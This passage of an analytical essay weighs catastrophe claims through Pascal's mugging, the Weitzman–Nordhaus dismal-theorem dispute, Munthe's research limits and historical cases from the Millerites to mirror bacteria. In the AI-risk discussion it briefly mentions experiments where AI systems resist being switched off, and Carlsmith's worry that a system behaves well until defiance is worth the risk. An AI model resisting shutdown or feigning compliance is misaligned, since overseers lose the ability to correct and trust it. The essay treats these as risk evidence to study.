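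The blogger agrees that reasoning from one chance in a sextillion is silly, partly because of the optimiser's curse. Someone who compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one they have overestimated. The more speculative the projects, the larger the errors in the estimates, and the more likely it is that the top project ranks first because of an error. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people sometimes misapply the term to any case with high stakes, though it should apply only when the probability is also very small.

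The blogger then argues that uncertainty about whether a technology will cause extinction is enough to justify strict regulation. Like the case for halting AI because nobody can rule out disaster, this argument would apply to almost any new technology, including malaria vaccines and batteries, the blogger's own examples of safe ones. The blogger distinguishes AI from these on the grounds that its own developers assign a substantial probability to extinction, so the argument depends on whether their estimates are credible.

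### Where the percentages come from

The blogger's own estimate is "maybe 1%", the answer they would give with a gun to their head. Bostrom's Pascal also gives his number under pressure, after the mugger keeps asking exactly how low the probability is. People who can't calculate a probability but feel obliged to state one will probably choose a familiar figure, and few of them think in billionths. Experts' survey answers may have the same weakness. If people choose 1% only because it is the smallest number that sounds reasonable, the fact that it isn't Pascalian is weak evidence about the actual risk.

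Critics who call AI risk a mugging also need to give a probability, and theirs is harder to defend. To get a total of one in ten billion from Carlsmith's six steps, they would have to give the steps an average probability of about 2% each. Two of the steps are that people will be able to build highly capable AI by 2070 and that the permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe. Hardly anyone who follows AI would put either as low as 2%. Some other step would then have to be far below 2%, and the critics should be able to say which one and why.

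As with the disagreeing forecasters, the average of the two views depends mostly on the higher figure. If the worried people's estimate of 1% has a 10% chance of being right, it alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the average, or eight million expected deaths. But that 10% needs a specific justification, such as experiments in which AI systems resist being switched off. Bostrom's mugger offered Pascal only his word, his strange appearance and a reminder, applicable to any claim, that everyone is fallible.

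### How much one person can change

The expected benefit of trying to prevent a catastrophe depends on how much the effort reduces the risk, and that reduction can be tiny even if the risk is large. A reader who works in AI safety made this point in a comment on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, saying that the best case for calling a career in AI safety a Pascal's mugging is that a typical person has a vanishingly small effect on the risk.

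Supporters of AI safety research have tried to show that the effect is not so small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will build superintelligent AI within a century, and that a team of five researchers could spend their careers raising the chance of making it safe by 0.3 percentage points. The team would then have a 0.03% chance of making the difference, and each member's share would be 0.006%, or about one in 17,000. If unsafe AI would kill everyone now alive, that share equals 480,000 expected lives saved. The assumptions may be far too optimistic, but one in 17,000 is vastly higher than one in 10 quadrillion. It is also much higher than a voter's chance of deciding a national election, and few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging.

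For a small donor, the probabilities do become tiny. Suppose that $1 billion of research would reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. A $100 donation is one ten-millionth of that sum, so it has about a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction, and an expected benefit of 0.8 lives. This is the same probability as in the last row of the table, but ten million such donations would together reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By contrast, if ten million people each gave their wallets to Bostrom's mugger, and each had an independent one-in-10-quadrillion chance of a reward, the chance that any of them received anything would be only one in a billion.

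Small effects on a vast future can create a Pascal's mugging even when the mugger claims no magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a stranger in a pub tries to persuade a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. Hiller and Hasan reply that at least some of these possibilities balance each other out. Buying the pint might delay someone on the way home and so lead to the birth of a great peacemaker, but it might just as easily lead to the birth of a tyrant.

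AI safety research is different only if people have some reason to expect it to do more good than harm. It might not, because making AI systems easier to control also makes them more useful, which could encourage companies to build powerful ones sooner. If the researcher in the earlier example has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, the expected benefit falls from 480,000 lives to 9,600. At even odds, it falls to zero. Someone choosing a career or a charity may therefore learn more by asking whether the work helps than by estimating the total risk precisely.

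Governments have less reason to worry that their actions are too small to matter. If the risk is 1%, a law that reduced it to 0.9% would save eight million lives in expectation, and the debate would be about whether the law worked and what it cost. But a government that restricted AI because of a one-in-ten-billion threat to 10¹⁶ future people could not consistently reject other claims with the same numbers. The floodgates objection succeeds against that argument. Advocates who start with a 10% risk but appeal to the size of the future when challenged have replaced a claim that evidence could support with one that anyone predicting doom could make.

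## Many catastrophes and one budget

A government that takes several catastrophe warnings seriously has to pay for its responses out of one budget. In 2009 the economists Martin Weitzman of Harvard and William Nordhaus of Yale argued over whether this makes it absurd to take such warnings seriously. Weitzman published a proof that seemed to justify almost unlimited spending against extreme climate change. Nordhaus replied that the proof would justify the same spending against asteroids, aliens and robots.

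### The dismal theorem

Expected losses are usually finite because the worst outcomes are so improbable that they contribute little. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that some dangers may be exceptions. Under the assumptions of his "dismal theorem", outcomes become more harmful faster than they become less probable, so the expected loss has no upper limit. A society that wanted to minimise that loss would give up nearly everything to remove the danger.

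Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, illustrates the idea with a building code. Planners first ignore earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years and ban building within 100 metres of a fault. They then repeat the analysis with 1,000-year earthquakes included, and again with 10,000-year ones. Usually the distance hardly changes, because the larger earthquakes are too rare to matter much. In the dismal case, the distance rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and keeps rising, so there is no best distance.

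The theorem concerns the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. Probabilities fall quickly in a thin tail and slowly in a fat one. Weitzman expects fat tails wherever people have to estimate a risk from limited experience. If a quantity follows a bell curve and a forecaster knows its average and spread exactly, the chance of a value more than ten standard deviations above the average is about one in 10²³. If she has to estimate both from five observations, the chance is more like one in a few thousand, because the true spread may be much larger than the five suggest. More observations would help, but nobody has observed a climate catastrophe of the kind Weitzman feared.

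Weitzman roughly estimated the chance of extreme warming by treating the 22 climate studies he had reviewed as equally credible, then allowing for carbon that warming might release from permafrost and the seabed. This gave a 5% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Nordhaus objected that Weitzman had exaggerated the tail by averaging the studies' upper limits, because combining partly independent studies should narrow the range. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that his argument would hold even if the chance of 10°C of warming were only 2%.

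### When the expected loss is infinite

Nordhaus simplified the theorem so that it depends on two numbers. Risk aversion, *a*, measures how steeply the harm grows as people become poorer. The other number, *k*, measures how thin the tail is, and a higher *k* makes extreme poverty less probable. If *c* is consumption, meaning what people have to live on, its utility is c^(1−a) ÷ (1−a), and the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to c^k. The expected loss is finite only if:

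k + 2 − a > 0

This is because, when consumption is already very low, each further halving multiplies the harm by 2^(a−1) and divides the probability of falling that far by 2^(k+1). The total expected harm stays finite only if the probability shrinks faster than the harm grows, which requires k + 1 > a − 1. Nordhaus gives one example where it stays finite and one where it doesn't.

| a | k | k + 2 − a | Each halving multiplies the harm by | Each halving divides the probability by | Expected loss |
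|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.8 | 5.7 | Finite |
| 3.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 5.7 | 4 | Infinite |

Both examples have fat tails, so a fat tail alone doesn't make the expected loss infinite. Weitzman's own version uses the value of one extra unit of consumption, which stays finite only if k + 1 − a is above zero. The first example narrowly fails that stricter test, although Nordhaus says it passes.

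To measure how fat real tails are, Nordhaus examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in about 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. His estimates of *k* from these and similar data ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. At a *k* of 3, the expected loss would be infinite only if risk aversion were 5 or more. He concluded that nobody had yet found a real danger to which the theorem clearly applies.

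This is a track-record test applied to the tail, and like other such tests it relies on past cases that differ from the one in question. Most of those collapses came from wars or turmoil in commodity prices, and a country in trouble could still trade with its neighbours or receive aid from them. The collapses are therefore weak evidence about a disaster that strikes every country at once. Nordhaus's data don't show that the tail of climate damage is thin, though Weitzman also had no data showing that it is fat enough to support his argument.

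### Nordhaus's list

The theorem's assumptions have strange consequences outside climate policy. Nordhaus imagines that an asteroid has a tiny chance of hitting the Earth and that people could deflect it for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, they should pay whether the chance is one in ten billion or one in 10^1,000,000.

Nordhaus had already turned this into a floodgates objection in his first reply to Weitzman, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he listed ten other dangers at least as uncertain as global warming, including strangelets, nanotechnology, runaway computer systems, rogue weeds, alien invaders and enslavement by advanced robots. He wrote that anyone who accepted the theorem would have to face an "infinity of infinitely bad outcomes".

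Weitzman called this rhetorical excess and accused Nordhaus of using guilt by association. He counted only about half a dozen other dangers as comparable to climate change. He named biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation, and accepted that each might deserve its own rough estimate.

All seven of Weitzman's dangers appear on Nordhaus's list, if pandemics count as the same entry as Nordhaus's emerging tropical diseases. Weitzman left out only the weeds, the aliens and the robots. The two economists therefore largely agreed about which dangers were worth naming, and both lists are short.

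But Weitzman's reply selects candidates for their "non-negligible probabilities", a test his theorem doesn't allow. If the loss is infinite, as in Pascal's wager, any probability above zero is enough, so alien invaders belong on the list too. Nordhaus's objection therefore succeeds against the theorem in its infinite form. Weitzman can keep his short list only if the loss is finite, and, as Rendall also points out, he doesn't seem to have meant that it was literally infinite.

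### What a cap on the loss does

Weitzman's original paper avoids infinity by giving civilisation a very large but finite value, much as governments put a finite value on preventing a death. Nordhaus suggests the same remedy. With a cap, probabilities matter again. Suppose people valued civilisation at 1,000 years of world output, at $100 trillion a year. Deflecting the asteroid would then be worth $10 trillion only if the chance of impact were above one in 10,000.

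The cap creates a different problem, because the answer now depends on its level. The next table uses Nordhaus's two examples and assumes that his probability formula holds from zero consumption up to today's level. Each row ignores any harm beyond a certain loss of consumption. The units are arbitrary, so only changes within a column matter.

| Worst loss counted | Expected loss if a = 2.5, k = 1.5 | Expected loss if a = 3.5, k = 1 |
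|---|---|---|
| 99% of consumption | 0.99 | 18 |
| 99.99% | 1.00 | 198 |
| 99.9999% | 1.00 | 1,998 |

In the first example, the choice of cap makes almost no difference. In the second, moving the cap from 99% to 99.9999% makes the expected loss about a hundred times larger, and an economist could not determine from observation which row to use. Weitzman considers the real message of his theorem to be that, although the infinity is easy to remove, the result remains extremely sensitive to assumptions about outcomes nobody has seen.

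He concludes that economists should admit how little they can learn from their models about extreme outcomes, and that governments should cut emissions more aggressively than the standard models imply, though he can't say by how much. This conclusion is reasonable but much weaker than the theorem seemed to imply. Once the loss is finite, anyone who wants a large sum spent on a danger has to defend an estimate of its probability as well as its harm. Nobody can support a probability high enough to justify spending a large sum on Nordhaus's aliens.

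The shortened list can still reflect weak reasoning about probabilities. Wagner and Weitzman (2015), in an extract from their book *Climate Shock*, compared eight possible planetary catastrophes, including asteroids, pandemics and robots that reproduce and take over the world. Their only stated reason for giving the robots a very small probability was that such a takeover "certainly hasn't happened before". Nobody had experienced ten degrees of man-made warming either, but they had independent reasons to worry about the climate, since chemistry and the geological record both link carbon dioxide to warming. They needed an equally specific reason to dismiss the robots.

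### Why a society might not avert every catastrophe it could

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of each danger and the loss it would cause, a government couldn't simply fund every precaution that was worth its cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that taking a set of precautions together can be a mistake even when each one passes a cost-benefit test.

In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two disasters are certain to strike at a future date unless people prevent them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and at that date. While both disasters threaten, people would pay up to 40% to prevent one of them, so each precaution seems worth buying. Martin and Pindyck set risk aversion at 2, so welfare in each period is −1 divided by consumption, and a total closer to zero is better.

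| Policy | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best policy is to prevent one of the two identical disasters and endure the other. Giving up 35% of their consumption makes people poorer, so giving up 35% of what remains hurts them more than the first sacrifice did.

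Many small precautions can add up in the same way. Suppose society faces a long list of catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%. Society should prevent only 17 of them if its risk aversion is 2, and only six if its risk aversion is 4. This version of Nordhaus's worry is more realistic because it requires only a long list of sensible proposals, not infinite losses.

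A government also can't start with the best project and work down the list. In another of their examples, which has three catastrophes, the government should not prevent the one most worth preventing on its own, because preventing the other two gives the best overall result. Finding the right combination can require comparing every possible set, and the number of sets doubles with each added catastrophe.

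Martin and Pindyck also tried rough figures for seven real dangers: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Preventing all seven would cost about 16% of consumption, and people would be willing to pay 34%, but it would still be better not to prevent some of them. With risk aversion of 2, a government should ignore climate change and earthquakes. With risk aversion of 4, it should act on climate change but ignore bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck stress that many of these inputs are guesses, and they did not include AI.

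Their result has limits. To get an answer, they had to assume tails thin enough to keep expected welfare finite, which excludes Weitzman's dismal case. They also model disasters that reduce consumption and can happen repeatedly, whereas extinction happens once. And the ordinary rule, to fund whatever is worth more than it costs, still works when there are only a few projects and they are small compared with the economy. A research programme on AI safety is small enough for that rule, but a worldwide halt to AI development might not be, particularly if Robin Hanson is right about how much growth it would sacrifice.

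### Munthe's black hole

The Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe doubts that research into a catastrophe claim has a natural limit, even though research seems to be the affordable part of responding to one. A regulator assessing a new drug eventually stops collecting evidence because patients need a decision more than they need extra certainty. If the possible harm is the end of humanity, a decision never seems more important than certainty, so each such danger could absorb all the time and money available. In *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019), Munthe asks how someone who takes these dangers seriously can justify stopping the research.

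Munthe had earlier compared such people to Pascal and asked why they weren't all attending Mass. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that the evidence for religious threats is much weaker than the evidence for the existential risks he worries about, and that he and others want only a moderate amount of investigation. Munthe objects that deciding how much evidence a danger needs before it deserves attention is the same problem as deciding how much to spend on clarifying it. He says people who believe the stakes are so enormous owe an explanation of why moderate investigation is enough.

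Part of the explanation is that research becomes less productive as the best ideas run out. Suppose a further $1 billion study has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a way to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, it would save 80 lives in expectation, or one for every $12.5 million. Hospitals and vaccination programmes can save lives for far less, so the money should go to them. But if the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate count equally, the same study would save 100 million lives in expectation, and there would be no obvious reason to stop funding such research. So the black hole is mainly a problem for people who give full weight to a vast future population.

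Munthe looks for a limit that would apply to them too. He uses the term "price of precaution" for what people give up for the sake of caution, including the direct cost of research, any new risks it creates, and the benefits people miss while they wait. He suggests two ways to limit this price.

One is to look for an option that is good enough. Munthe imagines ten ways of handling a new technology, numbered from 0 to 9. Option 0 is to use it immediately, option 9 is never to use it, and the options in between involve progressively more investigation. If option 5 is good enough, choosing any of options 1 to 4 would be irresponsible, and options 6 to 9 would require sacrifices that are hard to justify. But it is hard to say what counts as good enough. If it means a compromise between the stakes on each side, the threat of extinction outweighs everything else and the black hole problem returns.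 Munthe therefore prefers a fixed standard. He says, for example, that people need not give up clean drinking water or the fight against antibiotic resistance to fund an escape to other stars. He admits that he hasn't worked out where to set the standard.

His other suggestion, which he finds slightly more promising, is to decide before starting a project when it will end. He argues that people are reluctant to begin a vast task without a definite plan, and that once they have begun, they keep finding reasons to continue. Limits fixed in advance help with both problems. They can be somewhat arbitrary, since their purpose is to get a reasonable amount of work done.

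The second proposal, a fixed limit, is easier to use. It might help prevent cases like the European rules on genetically modified organisms, which lasted for decades after the original alarm had faded. But it could also end a project just before an important finding, so it would be sensible to specify what kind of new evidence would reopen the question.

### Matching the response to the evidence

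With Munthe's ten options, precaution is a matter of degree, and governments can respond to catastrophe claims in the same way. An official can read the argument for a claim in an afternoon. If the official finds no serious flaw, a small grant can pay specialists to check the argument's weakest step. If the evidence gets stronger, governments can fund larger programmes, prepare for an emergency and impose temporary restrictions. A permanent ban would need the strongest evidence, because it costs the most and is hard to reverse.

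The lower steps are cheap enough to take for many dangers at once. If governments spent $10 million investigating each of a hundred claims, they would spend $1 billion in total, or one part in 100,000 of a world output of $100 trillion. At that scale, the interactions that Martin and Pindyck describe hardly matter, and nobody has to choose between studying AI and studying asteroids, although expensive restrictions would still compete for the budget. Wagner and Weitzman similarly think that governments are nowhere near the point where catastrophe policies would threaten to use up all of a society's resources, though they accept that a society at that point would have to choose.

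Asteroids are their best example of a problem that modest spending could solve. They cite an American estimate that developing and testing a way to deflect one would take ten years and cost $2–3 billion. NASA ran such a test in 2022, crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changing its orbit.

Cheap research is most useful when its result could change a more expensive decision. According to Reason, the climate scientist James Annan made this point about Weitzman's fat tail. The amount the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles is fixed, but scientists don't yet know it precisely. If research showed that it was low, the worst outcomes would be much less likely, and governments might avoid spending trillions of dollars to prevent them. Researchers can combine this approach with Munthe's second proposal by stating beforehand which results would end the work and which would justify a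 more expensive response.

### The costs of inquiry

Investigating first costs money, but its other drawbacks are often worse. Munthe gives the example of a genetically modified crop that needs less pesticide but might harm wild plants or animals. While ecologists study it, farmers keep using the larger amount of pesticide on their existing crops. Research can also be dangerous, since a laboratory that collects viruses to prepare for a pandemic could accidentally start one. And people who profit from a hazard can call for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did for decades.

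The most serious drawback of studying a danger before acting is that it may grow in the meantime. Weitzman used this argument against waiting to see how bad climate change becomes. By his figures, about 70% of the carbon dioxide that people add to the air is still there after ten years, 35% after a century and 20% after a thousand years, so people who discover the danger late can't quickly undo it. Nordhaus was more optimistic. Reason reports that when he put extreme values into his climate model, humanity still had 80 years to eliminate emissions. Weitzman replied that nobody knows whether the warning signs would be clear enough, or whether governments could act on them in time.

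Some dangers give no warning. Nordhaus remarked that changing our minds about strangelets would be pointless in the microsecond after we discovered that the physicists were wrong. Research on such a danger has to come before the experiment.

When waiting is dangerous, a government can take temporary precautions while it investigates, as the biologists did when they suspended their experiments in 1974. Suppose an activity has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year it continues, and studying it will take five years. Continuing during the study would kill about 40 million people in expectation, a far greater loss than the cost of the study. But if the activity turns out to be harmless, suspending it would mean losing five years of its benefits for nothing. The choice therefore depends on how credible the 0.1% estimate is before the study begins, when the evidence is weakest.

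For AI, much depends on whether smaller failures would come before an irreversible one, which Carlsmith thinks is likely but not certain. If they would, governments could tighten their rules as the failures appeared. Otherwise, governments would have to impose the costly restrictions before the best evidence arrived. But anyone predicting doom can say that the evidence will arrive too late, so people who make this argument have to explain what would delay the evidence, as Weitzman did with carbon dioxide. For AI, the explanation might be Carlsmith's worry that a system would behave well until defiance was worth the risk. Researchers can partly test for this in existing systems.

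## Trying the filters on past and present catastrophe claims

We can try the three filters on past catastrophe claims if we use only what people knew at the time. The table covers five older claims and two current ones. It also includes a check for whether the case for heeding a claim depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

| Claim, and when to judge it | Supported mechanism? | Fits established science? | Independent experts agree? | Relies on a tiny probability? | Outcome |
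|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Coming, 1844 | No | Outside science | No | Yes | False |
| Collision with Nibiru, 2012 | Fails at the first step | Contradicts observation | No | Yes | False |
| Grey goo, 2000 | Specified but unsupported | Goes beyond it | No | Mostly | Nothing so far |
| Mass famine, 1968 | Apparently | Yes | Many agreed, few independently | No | False |
| Ozone depletion, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | No | True |
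| Mirror life, 2024 | For many steps | Mostly | On not building it | No | Open |
| Loss of control over AI, 2026 | Disputed | Goes beyond it | No | Not on most advocates' estimates | Open |

### The prophecy and the planet

William Miller, a farmer and lay preacher from New York State, worked out the date of Christ's return from a period of 2,300 days mentioned in the Book of Daniel. He read each day as a year and started counting in 457 BC, when a Persian king allowed the priest Ezra to return to Jerusalem. The count ends in 1843, or in 1844 after a correction for the missing year zero. His followers settled on 22 October 1844, and tens of thousands of Americans waited for the end that day.

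Miller's arithmetic is correct, and a reader can check every step. But the steps only derive a date from a text, and none describes what would cause the catastrophe. Other ministers read the same verse differently. An outsider who granted that Miller might be right would have had only that possibility to go on, and every rival prophet could have claimed the same.

The Nibiru story is a better test because most of its mechanism is sound. A planet that passed close to the Earth would cause enormous tides and earthquakes. The writer Zecharia Sitchin had claimed that ancient Mesopotamian texts described such a planet, with a 3,600-year orbit. Nancy Lieder, an American who said aliens had warned her of a passing planet, expected it in 2003. When it didn't come, believers moved the date to December 2012, the end of a cycle in the Maya calendar.

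The claim fails at its first step because the planet wasn't there. Newton's law of gravity shows roughly where it should have been. An object on such a long orbit would have been inside Neptune's orbit ten years before it arrived, and about as far away as Jupiter one year before. Jupiter is easy to see without a telescope, so anyone could have rejected the claim in 2011 by looking at the sky. Amateur astronomers all over the world, with no common employer, were looking every night, so their agreement was more independent than expert agreement usually is.

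### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, 36 doublings would turn one assembler into about 69 billion in ten hours. Given enough material, the assemblers would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. The fear was that escaped assemblers would turn every living thing into more assemblers, leaving a "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this fear to a wide audience in 2000.

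The doubling is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone could build an assembler that worked outdoors on whatever it found. Bacteria are very small and can copy themselves, but their copying stops because they run short of food and other organisms eat them. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a machine could not place atoms one by one because its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler answered that his design did not need such fingers, and that the molecular machinery in living cells already builds complicated molecules without them.

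Nobody had an assembler, or even a detailed plan for one, that they could examine to settle the argument. Hansson noticed that people in the nanotechnology debate described the feared devices only by what they would do, which left chemists very little to check. The claim deserved a brief examination in 2000 and received one. In 2004 Drexler himself, writing with Chris Phoenix, concluded that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators, so a runaway one was unlikely to arise by accident.

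### The famine that passed

The filters fail most clearly on the forecast of mass famine. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, whatever anyone did. The world's population was then about 3.5 billion and growing by 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years. The monsoon had failed in India in 1965 and 1966, and the United States had sent about a fifth of its wheat crop to prevent a famine there.

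Each step in the forecast had some evidence behind it. Farmers were already using most of the good land, poor countries could not afford to import much food, and donors had limited surpluses. Ecologists had watched animal populations outgrow their food supply and crash. The brothers William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a former diplomat, had come to a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Famine 1975!* The forecasters thought disaster was nearly certain, so their argument did not rely on a tiny probability.

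They were wrong about how fast yields could rise. India imported 18,000 tonnes of seed for new short-stemmed wheat varieties in 1966, and its 1968 harvest was a record. By 1970 the country was growing about 20 million tonnes of wheat a year, up from about 12 million in 1965. Famines in the 1970s killed millions of people, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia among other places, but far fewer than hundreds of millions.

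A careful reader in 1968 could have learned of the new wheat. Ehrlich had heard of it but doubted it would help in time. He wrote that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would feed itself by 1971. The plant breeders and Indian officials behind the programme were much more hopeful, which shows how narrow his circle was. The people he had met agreed with one another, but they relied on the same population projections and the same assumption about yields.

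Palladium describes a pattern that fits this case: forecasters show that a catastrophe is possible in principle, then jump to the claim that it will come soon. The first part of Ehrlich's argument is sound, because a population growing by 2% a year would multiply about 400 million times in a thousand years, and no farm could feed it. But his prediction of famine in the 1970s was a separate claim that needed its own evidence. Because a date doesn't look like a causal step, a filter that examines only those steps can easily miss it.

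The forecast was good enough to justify attention and research, but not drastic remedies, and the same can be true of other catastrophe claims. Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, was himself worried about population growth, and the money spent on crop research was well spent. But the Paddocks wanted the United States to stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India, and following this advice might have caused the famine they predicted. In 1976–77, during a period of emergency rule, India sterilised about eight million people, many of them under pressure.

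### Ozone, as it looked in 1974

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, in June 1974. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that protects living things from most of that ultraviolet light:

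Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so one atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

A track-record test would have counted against the 1974 warning that CFCs could destroy ozone, because nobody had measured any such loss and no industry had ever damaged the whole stratosphere. The warning does better under the filters. Chemists could measure the proposed reactions in a laboratory. James Lovelock had already found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, in amounts that suggested almost none had broken down. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying the exhaust of the planned space shuttle, had separately worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in this way. In 1976 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory, and two years later the United States banned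 most CFC spray cans.

The numbers were much less reliable than the mechanism. The Academy's central estimate of the eventual global loss was about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979 and a few per cent by 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over part of Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. None of the models had predicted this, because they left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds.

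Landau-Taylor lists CFCs among the pollution problems that industrial society solved. But industry replaced CFCs largely because governments restricted them, first in spray cans and then worldwide under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and governments acted because scientists had warned that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. Anyone counting failed prophecies could mistake a warning like this for a false one, because people prevented the harm it predicted.

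### Mirror life

The most recent claim to go through something like these filters concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every chiral molecule. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that such an organism might cause lethal infections in many species and spread across the world's ecosystems. They said nobody should make one.

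Their argument has several steps, with evidence of different quality for each:

- Scientists become able to build a mirror bacterium. They can already make long mirror-image strands of DNA and RNA and some large mirror proteins, but nobody has yet built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts. Adamala and colleagues think that making a mirror one is at least a decade away.
- It finds food outside the laboratory. *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, grows well on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror *E. coli* should do so too.
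- Immune systems largely fail to stop it. In experiments, enzymes had difficulty cutting up mirror proteins, which is how the body normally presents an invader to some of its defences, and the proteins did not reliably provoke antibodies.
- Its natural enemies fail too. The viruses that infect bacteria could not use a mirror cell, and many predators might be unable to digest one.
- People can't contain it. Laboratories have accidents, and nobody could distribute an antidote throughout the oceans and soil.

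This fully qualifies as a mechanism, and most of the later steps apply well-tested biology. The warning goes beyond established science when it moves from single molecules to a whole organism in an ecosystem. The UK Government's research note on mirror life says the mismatch might let a mirror bacterium escape the immune system, but might also prevent it from doing some of the things that make bacteria harmful, such as invading cells. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

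Immune systems may also be able to detect some mirror molecules. The bacterium that causes anthrax has a coat made from a right-handed amino acid, and a vaccine based on that coat has produced antibodies in mice. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) conclude that mammals would have some defence against mirror microbes, but say they would not want to rely on it.

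Ecologists disagree about whether mirror bacteria would spread. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports on modelling in which natural cells outcompete mirror ones in the wild. A simple model shows why the result depends on what kills the bacteria. Two strains compete for one scarce nutrient, and the strain that can survive on less of it wins. The minimum a strain needs is proportional to its death rate divided by how efficiently it takes up the nutrient. If mirror cells absorb the nutrient half as well as natural cells and die just as fast, they need twice as much and disappear. But if they die only a third as fast, because nothing eats them, they need two-thirds as much and take over. The important quantity is therefore how many causes of bacterial death depend on handedness, which researchers can measure.

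They can do so without making a mirror organism. A mirror-image antibiotic acting on an ordinary bacterium is the exact reflection of an ordinary antibiotic acting on a mirror bacterium, so both should work equally well. In *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, mirror versions of four approved antibiotics had little or no effect on ordinary bacteria, so the existing versions would probably fail against mirror bacteria. The computer simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* support this conclusion. *Microbial Primer* suggests also testing how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror-image nutrients. The most important experiment, checking whether immune systems really would miss a mirror bacterium, is still to come. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady wants laboratories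 to do it next, according to Ireland (2026) in *Danger in the mirror*.

Whether the warning passes the test of expert agreement depends on the question asked. Most of the 38 were sceptical at first, and some had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, so they argued against their own interest. But *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes) traces their shared inquiry to a suggestion from the biosecurity staff of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that in 2019 began paying for work on the subject by Kevin Esvelt, later one of the 38. Outside the group, opinions on the size of the danger vary widely. Of the scientists who answered Cara (2026) in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, one was terrified and another did not take the threat seriously, because no one had come close to making such an organism. That second answer addresses only the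 first step, and the 38 already concede the point in their warning.

People who disagree about the danger of mirror bacteria can still agree not to build them, because they would give up little, as Hansson's visitor to the arms factory did when he put down the pistol. Researchers want mirror proteins for long-lasting drugs, but they have other ways to make them, and Adamala and colleagues want that work to continue. Imperiale and Casadevall at one point use a weaker argument, that if an escape would be an existential risk, "even the remotest possibility" of one must be taken seriously. On its own, that reasoning is open to Pascal's mugging, but the case against building mirror bacteria doesn't depend on it. If building them had only a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, which is a large loss to risk for a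 more convenient way to make proteins.

The response has so far been modest. Scientists pointed out the danger as early as 1992, yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a project to build mirror cells. After the 2024 warning, Ireland reports, several American funders said they would not fund such work, a UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and participants at a 2025 conference on biotechnology signed a statement against creating mirror life. The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in March 2026 that international safeguards should be in place well before anyone can make it. By early 2026 there was no formal moratorium, and those who issued the warning believed that nobody was still trying to build a mirror bacterium. For institutions, taking this unprecedented doomsday claim seriously had involved some conferences, some small grants and the loss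 of a line of research that hardly anyone was pursuing.

### When three filters amount to one

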